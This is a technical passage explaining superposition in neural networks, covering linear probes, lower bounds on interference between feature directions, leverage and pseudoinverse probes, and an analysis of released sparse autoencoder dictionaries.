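# Reading superposed features: when orthogonal linear probes suffice and when circuits must handle interference

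## Background: features, linear probes, circuits and superposition

In a neural network, superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation. A layer with d neurons turns an input into a list of d numbers, the activation vector, and d is the layer's width. A feature is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". It may be on or off (1 or 0), or it may take a range of values, such as how favourable a review is. A language model plausibly has to represent far more features than any of its layers has neurons, and superposition is the leading explanation of how it can.

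Researchers ask how well someone with access to such a layer's activations can read a feature's value from them, and how the network itself can compute with features that share neurons.

### Features as directions

Most of the theory starts from one assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature i has a feature direction aᵢ, a vector with d entries, and the activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value zᵢ of its feature:

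h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here m is the number of features, and the dictionary is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The notation follows *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), which treats a feature's value as a property of the text alone. For example, whether a sentence is about dogs does not depend on whether a network processes it.

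Only the step from feature values to activations has to be a simple sum. The features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out. For example, a weighted sum of letters can't determine whether a text is in French. The hypothesis is also an approximation, so the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a remainder to the sum for whatever the listed features leave unexplained. In a trained network, nobody knows the directions in advance. Researchers have to estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. In theoretical work and toy models, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can calculate exactly.

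### Linear probes and interference

A linear probe for feature i is a vector bᵢ with d entries. Its reading is the inner product bᵢ·h, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results.

Linear probes go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a linear classifier to each of many layers of an image-recognition network and trained each one to predict the picture's category from that layer's activations. They blocked the probes' training signal from reaching the network, so training the probes did not change it. In ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, the probes' error rate fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last, and rarely rose along the way. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, since each layer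 works only from the one before. The error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. As an illustration, Alain and Bengio noted that a photograph of a lion would warn a person in time, while a printout of raw data would not, even if it carried more information. When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe cannot use.

Their probes were full classifiers, with added constants and a final step that produced probabilities. The theory mostly works with the bare inner product, and putting the sum for h into it gives the formula on which nearly everything else depends:

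bᵢ·h = (bᵢ·aᵢ)zᵢ + Σ (bᵢ·aⱼ)zⱼ, summed over every j other than i

The first term is the signal. One usually scales the probe so that bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, which makes the signal equal to the feature's value. The sum is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features. If bᵢ·aⱼ is positive, an active feature j raises the reading of feature i. Garg and colleagues call this positive interference, and they call it negative interference when feature j lowers the reading. Any remainder in h also adds its inner product with the probe to the reading.

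For example, a layer of two neurons might carry two on/off features, "cat" with direction (1, 0) and "happy" with direction (0.6, 0.8). For a text about a happy cat, the activation vector is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). A probe along the cat direction outputs 1.6, of which 1 is signal from "cat" and 0.6 is interference from "happy". For a happy text with no cat, the same probe outputs 0.6, although the right answer is 0.

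Whether that matters depends on what the reader needs. A value reading, which must give the feature's number within a stated error, is off by 0.6 whenever the text is happy. A yes/no reading only has to determine whether a cat is present. The four possible texts give 0, 0.6, 1 and 1.6, so a threshold at 0.8 always sorts them correctly.

The reader can also use a better probe for "cat", the vector (1, −0.75). It has inner product 1 with the cat direction and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the happy direction, so it reads "cat" exactly in all four cases. The matching probe for "happy" is (0, 1.25). Garg and colleagues use the same pair of features to show that a probe direction need not equal the feature direction. Each probe only has to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the *other* feature's direction, and the two exact probes here are not orthogonal to each other. Orthogonal probes that point along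 the feature directions read without interference only if those directions are orthogonal, and a layer of width d has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. With more features than dimensions, no set of linear probes can read every feature without interference for every combination of values.

### Why few features may be active at once

An example with three features in two dimensions shows a further consequence of crowding. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, represent colours in a plane. Red points along (1, 0), and green and blue point 120 degrees to either side. Any two of these directions have inner product −1/2. A colour is a mixture of red, green and blue, each in an amount between 0 and 1.

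A dark red, with red at one third and green and blue at zero, maps to the point (1/3, 0). A salmon pink, with red at 1 and green and blue at two thirds each, maps to the same point because equal amounts of all three directions cancel. Since the two colours have the same activation vector, no method of reading, linear or otherwise, can tell them apart. If at most two of the three components may be active, each point corresponds to only one colour, but this excludes salmon and white, which use all three.

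This restriction is sparsity. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the regime of interest as one where k, the number of features active on one input, is much smaller than d, and d is much smaller than m. Language seems to fit this regime, since any given paragraph touches on a tiny fraction of the things a paragraph could be about. The sum in the interference formula runs over all the other features, but inactive features have value zero, so sparsity limits the interference. With 100,000 features of which 20 are active, at most 20 terms disturb any one reading.

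Superposition occurs when a layer carries more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. Unless "carries" is defined, any set of overlapping vectors would qualify. Shi and colleagues start their definition from the overlap between directions, but also require that a single decoder recover every feature to within a stated error. The decoder can be nonlinear, which greatly affects what counts as superposition.

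### ReLU neurons and circuits

The most common nonlinear step in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Before setting negative values to zero, the neuron is a linear probe on the previous layer, with its weights as the probe direction, and it picks up interference by the same formula.

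The ReLU can then remove some of this interference. It sets negative interference on an absent feature to zero, and it does the same to small positive interference if the bias is negative enough. If a neuron has the cat direction as its weights and a bias of −0.6, the four readings 0, 0.6, 1 and 1.6 become 0, 0, 0.4 and 1. The neuron now outputs zero whenever there is no cat. Its output is still higher for a happy cat than for a sad one, and its output for the sad cat is now too low.

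Shi and colleagues work out an extreme case, with two on/off features, z₁ and z₂, in a single dimension. The first has direction +1 and the second −1, so the activation is z₁ − z₂. Applying a ReLU to the activation reads the first feature, and applying one to its negative reads the second. Both readings are correct unless the two features are on together, when the activation is zero and both features seem absent. If each feature is on for 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, the ReLU readings account for about 95 per cent of the variance in each feature. The best linear reading accounts for half, however rare the features are.

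Training can produce such arrangements on its own. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the networks represented the most important ones along orthogonal directions, as many as there were dimensions, and dropped the rest. A purely linear version did the same at every level of sparsity. With a ReLU and sparse features, the networks could represent more features than they had dimensions. For example, five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5 per cent of inputs, pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon. The paper gave the field its standard model and most of its vocabulary, though Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much would carry over to real networks.

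A circuit here means the weights and neurons that compute one output feature from input features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used the word more broadly, for any group of linked features and the weights between them. They traced several circuits in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In one, a neuron detects cars from wheels low in its field of view and windows above them. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They guessed that it frees neurons for other work, and that a later layer can still tell whether a car or a dog is present as long as the two seldom appear in the same place.

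### Neurons with several meanings

The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. Superposition produces them, since a network with more features than neurons must have some neurons that respond to several features. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition.

Shi and colleagues give the simplest counterexample. In a layer of two neurons that each represent one feature, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees turns them into roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so two probes along them read both features without interference. The layer has enough dimensions for both features, but they don't line up with the neurons. Rotating the axes back gives each neuron a single meaning again. Rotation can't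 do this for features in superposition, because their directions aren't all orthogonal and rotation preserves the inner products between them.

A neuron can also respond to several features when the network has enough room to represent them separately. For example, a network can compute the product of two numbers x and y from the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, using some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. Each neuron then depends on both numbers, even though the network has room for each of them. This overlap can also arise by chance. In experiments by Lecomte and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, the networks had at least as many neurons as features, but the random starting weights sometimes happened to link several features most strongly to the same neuron, and training left them there.

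A list of what each neuron responds to cannot establish superposition. That requires evidence about the feature directions and a count of readable features that exceeds the width. This matters in practice because a method that finds the right rotation will separate orthogonal features that are mixed across neurons, but it won't remove interference between features in superposition.

### Reading from outside and computing inside

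A researcher's probes sit outside the network, so adding one changes neither the activations nor the readings of existing probes. She can therefore use a separate probe for every feature she wants to read. She must supply the storage, which can be large. Alain and Bengio found that a single probe on the early layers of Inception v3, which have a few million activations, could take up gigabytes. She can also fit each probe separately, use a yes/no reading where a value reading is too noisy, and discard the probes that don't work.

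If a layer with d neurons must compute more than d output features, its circuits have to share neurons. An input that activates one circuit then disturbs neurons that another circuit relies on, and the disturbance carries into the next layer. The smallest worked example is the absolute value of a number x, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and so takes two neurons. Computing it for 100 features would take 200 neurons if each feature had its own circuit. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with only 40 neurons on all 100, and when the features were sparse enough, it learned to approximate the absolute value of more features than it had neurons.

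Shi and colleagues note that a layer may preserve a set of on/off features without computing which pairs of them are on together. Accurate probe readings therefore do not show that the network can compute with those features. For example, linear probes recover "cat" and "happy" exactly from the two-neuron layer above, but no linear probe on that layer outputs 1 for a happy cat and 0 for the other three texts. Computing that output requires a nonlinear step, and the network needs neurons to perform it.

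## Counting dimensions: what orthogonal probes can and cannot read

The number of dimensions in a layer limits how many features linear probes can recover exactly. If there are more features than that limit, the readings must contain at least a certain amount of interference. Both results follow from linear algebra alone, so they hold for any network, trained or not. The limits are much looser for yes/no readings than for exact values.

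### Orthogonal feature directions

If the feature directions are mutually orthogonal, the probe for feature i is the feature's direction aᵢ divided by its squared length, bᵢ = aᵢ/|aᵢ|². This probe has inner product 1 with aᵢ and 0 with every other feature direction, so its reading equals zᵢ. This holds for any feature values, so the features need not be sparse.

A layer of width d has room for at most d such directions. To see why, suppose that some combination of mutually orthogonal nonzero vectors adds up to zero:

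c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₘaₘ = 0

Taking the inner product of both sides with aᵢ removes every term but one and leaves cᵢ|aᵢ|² = 0, so cᵢ is zero. This holds for every i, so the vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. A space of d dimensions has at most d linearly independent vectors, so a layer with 4,096 neurons can carry up to 4,096 features that orthogonal probes read exactly. Any further feature direction overlaps at least one of the first 4,096.

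The number of feature directions that can be mutually orthogonal is limited by the dimension of the space they span, which can be smaller than the layer's width d. If all the feature directions lie in one plane, at most two of them can be mutually orthogonal, even in a layer with thousands of neurons, and 2 replaces d in everything that follows.

### Exact probes for directions that are not orthogonal

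Linear probes can read features exactly if the feature directions are linearly independent, even if they are not orthogonal. If aᵢ is not a linear combination of the other feature directions, it has a nonzero component orthogonal to all of them. A probe along that component responds only to feature i and can be scaled so that the response is 1. The exact probes for "cat" and "happy" were of this kind.

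These probes are more sensitive to noise. Take two directions of length 1 that are 30 degrees apart, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.87, 0.5). The exact probe for the first feature is (1, −1.73), which has inner product 1 with a₁ and 0.87 − 0.87 = 0 with a₂. The exact probe for the second is (0, 2), and both probes have length 2. If each neuron's activation contains independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the reading of a probe of length L has standard deviation Lσ. The exact probes are therefore twice as noisy as a probe of length 1 along the feature direction.

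For two unit directions at an angle θ, the exact probes have length 1/sin θ, which is 1 at a right angle, 1.25 for "cat" and "happy", 5.8 at 10 degrees, and 57 at 1 degree. Exact probes can in principle separate two nearly parallel features, but even a small disturbance in the activations can be larger than the difference between them.

So an exact probe is not always the most accurate one. In the 30-degree example, the plain probe (1, 0) outputs z₁ + 0.87z₂ plus noise with standard deviation σ. Its mean squared error is σ² + 0.75 times the average of z₂², while the exact probe's is 4σ². The exact probe is more accurate when σ² is less than a quarter of the average of z₂², which is σ below about 0.11 if the second feature is on for 5 per cent of inputs. With more noise, the plain probe is more accurate on average, although its reading is off by 0.87 whenever the second feature is on.

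Whether the reading is exact depends only on the inner products between probes and feature directions, not on the angle between the probes. The two exact probes above are 150 degrees apart. If the layer has a third neuron that neither feature uses, extending the probes to (1, −1.73, 1.86) and (0, 2, 1.86) makes them orthogonal to each other. Their signal and interference stay the same because both feature directions have a zero in the third place. But the probes' length grows from 2 to 2.73, so they pick up more noise.

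### More features than dimensions

For a larger set of m features, those inner products form an m × m matrix M, where the entry in row i and column j is bᵢ·aⱼ. The diagonal entries are each probe's response to its own feature, and the other entries measure interference. If the features can take any combination of values, the probes read them all without error only when M is the identity matrix.

Every row of M is a weighted sum of the same d lists, one per neuron. Each list contains that neuron's entry in each of the m feature directions, and the weights are the d entries of that row's probe. So M has rank at most d. The identity matrix has rank m, so when m is larger than d, M cannot be the identity, whatever directions the network uses and whatever probes the reader chooses.

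Some individual features may still be read exactly when a layer has more features than dimensions. Suppose three features in a plane have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe along (1, 0) reads the first feature exactly, but the other two cancel out when both are at full strength. Similarly, a layer of 4,096 neurons could give exact readings of 4,095 features and put another 36,865 in the one remaining dimension, where linear probes could hardly separate them. Dimension counting limits the set of features as a whole, so a good reading of one feature is no evidence that the rest can be read well.

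### How small the interference can be

The same table gives the minimum amount of interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove this bound in full in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, using a standard argument about a matrix's rank and trace (the sum of its diagonal entries). The argument requires every probe to respond to its own feature with a value of exactly 1, so that the trace of M is m.

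The proof uses the singular values of M, a set of nonnegative numbers that measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. A matrix of rank d has only d nonzero singular values. Their sum is at least the trace, and their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. Now, if d numbers have a sum of at least m, their squares add up to at least m²/d, which happens when all of them equal m/d. The squared entries of M therefore add up to at least m²/d. The m ones on the diagonal account for m of this, which leaves

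sum of squared interference ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d

There are m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal, one for each pairing of a probe with another feature. Dividing by that number gives

mean squared interference per pair ≥ (m − d)/(d(m − 1))

Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane provide a check on the bound. With m = 3 and d = 2, the bound is 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4. A probe along any one of the directions has inner product −1/2 with each of the other two. The square of −1/2 is 1/4, which equals the bound, so no other choice of three directions and three probes in the plane does better on average.

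The scaling condition matters because shrinking a probe can make its interference arbitrarily small. With the same three vectors, Borobia and colleagues multiply the first probe by 1/10 and the other two by 1/20. The largest interference falls to 1/20, a tenth of the supposed minimum of 1/2. But the probes' responses to their own features also fall, to 1/10 and 1/20. Rescaling each probe to respond to its own feature with strength 1 brings the interference back to 1/2. The bound concerns the ratio of interference to signal. When Borobia and colleagues let an optimiser adjust the probes without the scaling condition, it reduced interference by shrinking them.

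For a layer of realistic size, with d = 4,096 and m = 40,960, the mean square is at least 36,864/(4,096 × 40,959), or about 0.00022. Its square root, the typical interference per pair, is about 0.015. The table below gives the minimum for other numbers of features at the same width. The last column gives the total squared interference from all other features on a probe, averaged over probes, which is m/d − 1.

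| Features (m) | Typical interference per pair, at least | Total squared interference per probe, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,097 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 1 |
| 40,960 | 0.015 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 243 |

Once there are several times as many features as dimensions, adding more barely changes the minimum overlap for a typical pair, which levels off at 1/√d, or 1/64 here. The total overlap keeps growing because each probe overlaps with more features. The number of active features determines how much of that total affects a given reading.

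The bound also limits how accurately probes can read values when only one feature is active. Suppose each probe must output 1 for its own feature and 0 for any other, with an error of at most δ. Borobia and colleagues derive from the same inequality that δ/(1 − δ) is at least the typical interference in the table. For 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, δ is at least 0.0146, so no set of linear probes can guarantee an error of 0.01 or less. For the three vectors at 120 degrees, δ is at least 1/3. Probes two thirds the usual length reach this minimum, outputting 2/3 for their own feature and −1/3 for the others.

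### What the average leaves out

Different arrangements can have the same mean squared interference. Borobia and colleagues describe a layer that uses each of d orthogonal directions for several features. With ten features on each of 4,096 directions, a probe for one feature has interference of 1 from each of the nine others on its direction and none from the remaining 40,950. The squares add up to 9, exactly the minimum in the table, but no method can distinguish the ten features on one direction. Spreading the same total evenly would give interference of about 0.015 between every pair, which is far more useful when few features are active.

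The five directions of a regular pentagon also reach the minimum mean squared inner product, which is 0.375 for m = 5 and d = 2, or 0.61 after taking the square root. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.31 and directions further apart have one of −0.81, so the worst pairs overlap noticeably more than the average.

The number of features still matters for the worst pair after the average has levelled off. Garg and colleagues use a theorem by Alon (2003) on matrices close to the identity. If an m × m matrix has ones on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than ε in absolute value, its rank must be at least proportional to log m/(ε² log(1/ε)), for ε between 1/√m and 1/2. The rank of M is at most d, so a layer of fixed width cannot keep every pair below the same small ε as features are added indefinitely. The limit still allows many features, because multiplying their number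 by ten only adds a constant to log m.

A reader who cares about average error may also prefer probes with a response below 1. Shi and colleagues derive a limit for linear probes of any scale, assuming no noise and uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance. The mean squared errors of all m readings add up to at least m − d times the variance of one feature, so linear probes can account for at most d/m of the variance, averaged over the features. This limit is one half for two features in one dimension, as in the earlier example with directions +1 and −1, and one tenth for 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions.

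Probes with a response of 1 do much worse by this measure. Even on the best arrangement, their mean squared error is nine times the feature's variance, whereas always guessing the feature's average would give an error equal to the variance. For rare features, nine times the variance can still be small compared with the difference between on and off. An on/off feature that is on for one input in a thousand has a variance of about 0.001, so the probe's mean squared error would be about 0.009. The result applies only to linear reconstruction at one layer, and Shi and colleagues caution that it does not directly limit a nonlinear decoder or the network's performance on its task.

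### Yes/no readings on a circle

If features are either on or off and only one is ever active, linear probes with a threshold can distinguish any number of them in two dimensions. Suppose m unit feature vectors are spaced evenly around a circle. A probe along one of them outputs 1 when that feature is on and less than 1 when any other is on, because two different unit vectors have an inner product below 1. A threshold just under 1 therefore detects that feature without error. Geometrically, a straight line can separate any one of the points on the circle from all the others.

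The margin for error shrinks as the number of features m grows, roughly in proportion to 1/m². An adjacent feature produces a reading equal to the cosine of 360/m degrees. The gap between this and 1 is 0.69 for five features, 0.19 for ten, 0.05 for twenty and 0.002 for a hundred. With a hundred features and a threshold halfway across the gap, an error of 0.001 in the reading is enough to produce a wrong answer.

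Probes can't read feature values accurately on such a crowded circle, because the probe for an absent feature outputs 0.998 when its neighbour is on. Whether a trained network would use this arrangement depends on which errors its training penalises. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the purely linear networks kept only as many features as they had dimensions, because the loss penalised false readings of absent features. *Alternative Models of Superposition* describes a variant whose training loss focuses on reconstructing the active features. That variant fit dozens of features into two dimensions without any nonlinearity.

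The circular arrangement stops working when two features can be on together. In the pentagon, feature 1's neighbours are features 2 and 5. The probe for feature 1 outputs 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 when feature 1 is on together with feature 3 or feature 4, but it outputs a higher value, 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, when features 2 and 5 are on and feature 1 is off.

No other linear probe or threshold fixes this. The activation vectors for "1 and 3" and "1 and 4" average to 0.19a₁, which lies between the vectors for "3 and 4" (−1.62a₁) and "2 and 5" (0.62a₁). A linear probe's reading of that average therefore lies between its readings of the two cases without feature 1. If both of those readings fall below the threshold, the reading of the average does too, so the probe misses feature 1 in at least one of the two cases that contain it.

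Borobia and colleagues extend this argument to any number of dimensions. Suppose a layer with d dimensions carries more than d + 1 features. If more than d/2 of them (rounded up) can be active at once, no arrangement of the feature directions lets thresholds on linear probes work for every feature and every combination. The limit is one active feature in two dimensions, which agrees with the pentagon, and 2,048 in 4,096 dimensions. This limit is for the best possible arrangement, and an actual set of directions may fail with far fewer active features.

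Three directions at 120 degrees fall outside this result, since three is only d + 1. Thresholds work there for up to two active features. A probe along one direction outputs 1 or 1/2 when its feature is on, and 0, −1/2 or −1 when it is off, so a threshold of 1/4 separates on from off. The probe's output can still differ from the feature's true value by as much as 1, since it is −1 when the feature is off and the other two are on. With all three on, thresholds fail too, because the directions cancel as they did for the colours.

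### Features that depend on one another

The counting argument assumes that features can vary independently. When they cannot, a layer may allow exact readings of more features than it has dimensions. Suppose the three directions at 120 degrees stand for three languages, and every text is in exactly one of them. Then (2/3)aᵢ·h + 1/3 is exactly 1 if the text is in language i and 0 otherwise. Two dimensions are enough because the three values always add up to 1, so any two of them determine the third.

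Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, proposed a larger hypothetical case in which a language model has features for 1,000 animals, all in the same 50-dimensional subspace of its activations. The directions for 50 attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length, span that subspace. Each animal's direction is a combination of the attribute directions, with coefficients of around 1/√50, or 0.14. An elephant, for instance, has a positive coefficient for size.

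Suppose the attribute directions are orthogonal and have length 1. Fifty orthogonal probes then read the attributes exactly. A probe along the elephant direction outputs 1 for an elephant and typically about ±0.14 for another animal, so a threshold can usually pick out the elephant. This interference is close to the lowest possible average for 1,000 features in 50 dimensions, which is 0.138 per pair. With one such probe per animal, the reader has working probes for 1,050 features in 50 dimensions.

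However, the activation vector is not a sum of 1,050 separate contributions. For a text about an elephant, it equals the elephant direction, and it also equals the sum of the fifty attribute directions weighted by the elephant's coefficients. Adding the two descriptions gives twice the activation vector. Halving every amount corrects the total, but then the elephant feature has a value of 1/2, while the probe along its direction outputs 1. Anyone tracing a circuit that uses the elephant feature would find half its input coming from "elephant" and the other half from the fifty attributes.

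Bushnaq thinks neither set of features is enough by itself, because different circuits may use different sets. Describing a circuit that stores a fact about elephants takes one connection with animal features but fifty with attribute features. Describing a circuit that links furry animals to allergies takes one connection with attribute features but a thousand small ones with animal features.

Commenters objected that such a model has no real elephant feature, only a habitual combination of attributes, and that it could not represent an elephant with unusual ones. Bushnaq answered that it could if only a few attributes were unusual. The model can represent a tiny elephant as the elephant direction minus the size direction. The elephant probe then outputs 1 − 0.14 = 0.86, and the size probe outputs 0.14 − 1 = −0.86, so both readings are still clear. About seven attributes opposite to the elephant's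 usual ones would reduce the elephant reading to zero. Bushnaq pointed out that random feature directions also work only when few features are active at a time. He guessed that overlapping sets of features like these are common in language models, but the example is a thought experiment without measurements.

The case also shows that interference depends on how the researcher defines a feature. On a text about an ordinary elephant, the size probe outputs 0.14. If size is a quantity that every animal has, this is the correct value. If "large" is a separate on/off feature that the text doesn't mention, the 0.14 is interference from "elephant". The activations and the probe are the same under both definitions, so a researcher must decide what each feature's value should be on each input before she can measure the error.

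## Choosing a probe direction and measuring its interference

The lower bound on interference holds for every dictionary and every set of probes. In practice, training has already fixed the feature directions, so a researcher can choose only the probes. She can use the feature direction itself, calculate a probe from the whole dictionary, or fit one to labelled examples. The best choice depends on what she knows and on how often the other features are active.

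### Three probes for the same feature

Borobia and colleagues use three unit vectors in a plane as a counterexample in one of their proofs. The same vectors make a convenient test case for probes:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.25, 0.97), a₃ = (0.25, −0.97)

Feature 1 has an inner product of 0.25 with each of the others, and features 2 and 3 have an inner product of −0.875 with each other.

The simplest probe for feature 2 is a₂ itself. It requires no knowledge of the other directions, but because it ignores them, every overlap with a₂ enters the reading in full. The probe responds with 1 to feature 2, 0.25 to feature 1 and −0.875 to feature 3. The squares of the last two responses add up to 0.83.

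A researcher who knows the whole dictionary can find the probe with the least total squared interference. Let S be the d × d matrix a₁a₁ᵀ + … + aₘaₘᵀ. The squared responses of a probe b to all m features add up to bᵀSb. If b responds to its own feature with exactly 1, that feature contributes 1 to the sum and interference makes up the rest. She therefore has to minimise bᵀSb while keeping b·aᵢ = 1. The solution is proportional to S⁻¹aᵢ, and the condition fixes its length:

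bᵢ = S⁻¹aᵢ / (aᵢᵀS⁻¹aᵢ)

The vectors S⁻¹aᵢ are the rows of the dictionary's pseudoinverse, the usual substitute for an inverse when a matrix has more columns than rows. The formula works whenever the feature directions span the layer, because S then has an inverse. Borobia and colleagues trace the formula to a 1969 method for picking one signal out of a sensor array's readings.

In the example, S is diagonal with entries 9/8 and 15/8, and the rescaled pseudoinverse probe for feature 2 is (0.4, 0.93). Its response is 0.4 to feature 1 and −0.8 to feature 3, so its squared interference is 0.80 instead of 0.83. The probe for feature 1 is still (1, 0).

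This probe's accuracy depends on how complete the dictionary is. If the dictionary omits feature 3, the same formula gives (0, 1.03). That probe appears to read feature 2 exactly, but it outputs −1 whenever feature 3 is on alone. The formula also gives every feature equal weight, regardless of how often it is active.

A probe can be fitted without a dictionary, using activations labelled for the feature. Linear regression finds the probe and constant that minimise the mean squared error on those examples. If the features are independent, the fitted probe is again proportional to S⁻¹aᵢ, but with each term aⱼaⱼᵀ in S weighted by the variance of feature j. If the variances are also equal, the fitted probe is therefore a multiple of the pseudoinverse probe.

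They differ when the variances are unequal. Suppose features 1 and 2 are each on for 10 per cent of inputs and feature 3 is on for 1 per cent. After rescaling, the fitted probe for feature 2 is (0.05, 1.02). The table compares this probe with the other two. The last two columns give the variance of the interference on these inputs and on inputs where feature 3 is as common as features 1 and 2.

| Probe for feature 2 | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 3 | Total squared interference | Variance, feature 3 on for 1% | Variance, feature 3 on for 10% |
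|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature direction | 0.25 | −0.875 | 0.83 | 0.013 | 0.075 |
| Rescaled pseudoinverse | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Fitted, with feature 3 on for 1% | 0.05 | −0.97 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.086 |

When feature 3 is rare, the pseudoinverse probe is the worst of the three, even though it has the least total squared interference. It reduces interference from feature 3 but adds interference from a feature that appears often. The fitted probe is the best on the inputs it was fitted to, but it becomes the worst once feature 3 is common.

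Fitting can also miss a better probe even when the data is right. Borobia and colleagues found that in each of 80 small trained networks, the network's own output weights scored higher than the probes their procedure had selected. The procedure was supposed to maximise this score and could have chosen those weights.

In larger dictionaries, the benefit of the pseudoinverse depends on how crowded the layer is. Borobia and colleagues generated random unit directions in 128 dimensions and used each one as its own probe. With 256 features, the mean squared interference was twice the lower bound, and with 2,048 features it was only 7 per cent above it. The rescaled pseudoinverse comes within about 1 per cent of the bound for 200 random features in 100 dimensions, and within 0.1 per cent for the 2,048. For random directions, then, the pseudoinverse roughly halves the squared interference when there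 are twice as many features as dimensions, but reduces it by only about 6 per cent when there are sixteen times as many.

### Rescaling before comparing

The three probes in the table can be compared fairly because they all respond to feature 2 with strength 1. On this scale, the pseudoinverse probe has a squared interference of 0.80, 3 per cent less than the feature direction's 0.83. Before rescaling, the pseudoinverse probe is (0.22, 0.52) and its squared interference is only 0.25, which is 70 per cent less than the feature direction's, but mostly because it responds to feature 2 with a strength of only 0.56.

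Fitted probes also need rescaling before their directions are compared, because regression tends to produce responses below 1. The probe fitted above has a response of 0.90 to feature 2 before rescaling.

Rescaling a probe doesn't change its yes/no readings as long as the threshold changes by the same factor. Applying one threshold to probes of different strengths can cause mistakes. A threshold of 1/2 is in the middle of the range for a probe with response 1, but the unscaled pseudoinverse probe's output barely exceeds it when only feature 2 is on. If a probe's response to its own feature is close to zero, rescaling magnifies everything else. The software that Borobia and colleagues released reports such a probe as degenerate instead of scoring it.

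### Leverage

The denominator in the pseudoinverse formula, aᵢᵀS⁻¹aᵢ, is the leverage of feature i, written ℓᵢ here. It equals the unscaled pseudoinverse probe's response to its own feature and lies between 0 and 1. The least total squared interference that any probe for feature i can have is

1/ℓᵢ − 1

A feature with leverage 1 can be read exactly. At a leverage of 1/2 the minimum is 1, and at 1/16 it is 15.

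The leverages of all m features add up to d, so we can think of a feature's leverage as its share of the layer's dimensions. In the example, the leverages are 8/9, 5/9 and 5/9, which add up to 2. Feature 1 has the largest share because the other two directions overlap mostly with each other.

Leverage also limits how small the coefficients can be when other feature directions combine to give aᵢ. Borobia and colleagues show that the squares of these coefficients add up to at least ℓᵢ/(1 − ℓᵢ). For feature 1, the only such combination is 2a₂ + 2a₃, with a sum of squares of 8. Feature 2 needs much smaller coefficients, since a₂ = 0.5a₁ − a₃, with a sum of squares of 1.25.

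Adding up the minimum interference over all features gives the least that this particular dictionary allows. If all leverages equal the average, c = d/m, the total is m²/d − m, which is the lower bound. Otherwise it exceeds the bound by exactly

Σ (ℓᵢ − c)²/(c²ℓᵢ)

So a dictionary's excess over the bound comes entirely from uneven leverage. In the example, the minimum total is 0.125 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.725 and the bound is 1.5. Feature 1 accounts for 0.125 of the 0.225 excess, and each of the other two features accounts for 0.05.

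The ratio of the two totals, 1.725/1.5 = 1.15, depends only on the dictionary. If the researcher uses the feature directions as probes instead, the total rises to 1.78, or 1.19 times the bound. This is the product of 1.15 from the dictionary and 1.03 from her choice of probes. A published ratio calculated with the rescaled pseudoinverse therefore gives no information about the probes or decoder that the network itself uses.

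Features with low leverage dominate the excess because ℓᵢ is in the denominator. A feature with half the average leverage adds three times as much as one with 1.5 times the average.

A dictionary with evenly distributed leverage may still not be useful. The earlier layer with ten features on each direction has perfectly even leverage, but no method can tell those ten apart. Leverage also doesn't measure noise. Squeezing the activation space along one axis can make the probes much longer, and so noisier, without changing any of the leverages, as long as the feature directions aren't rescaled afterwards.

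### Released dictionaries and random ones

Borobia and colleagues calculated these ratios for 40 matrices that other groups had released. Twenty-four are the decoders of sparse autoencoders, whose columns are the learned feature directions: eleven for Qwen language models, three for Pythia-160m and ten for SmolLM2-135M. The other sixteen come from the feed-forward blocks of the language model LFM2.5-350M, although the paper's introduction describes all 40 as sparse autoencoders. Each column in these sixteen is the vector that one neuron adds to the model's activations, so it is a feature direction only if each neuron counts as a feature.

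The matrices have between 4.5 and 85 times as many columns as dimensions, in layers of 576 to 4,096 neurons. Borobia and colleagues first scaled every column to length 1, because leverage depends on the lengths of the feature directions as well as where they point. For comparison, they drew seven random dictionaries of the same shapes.

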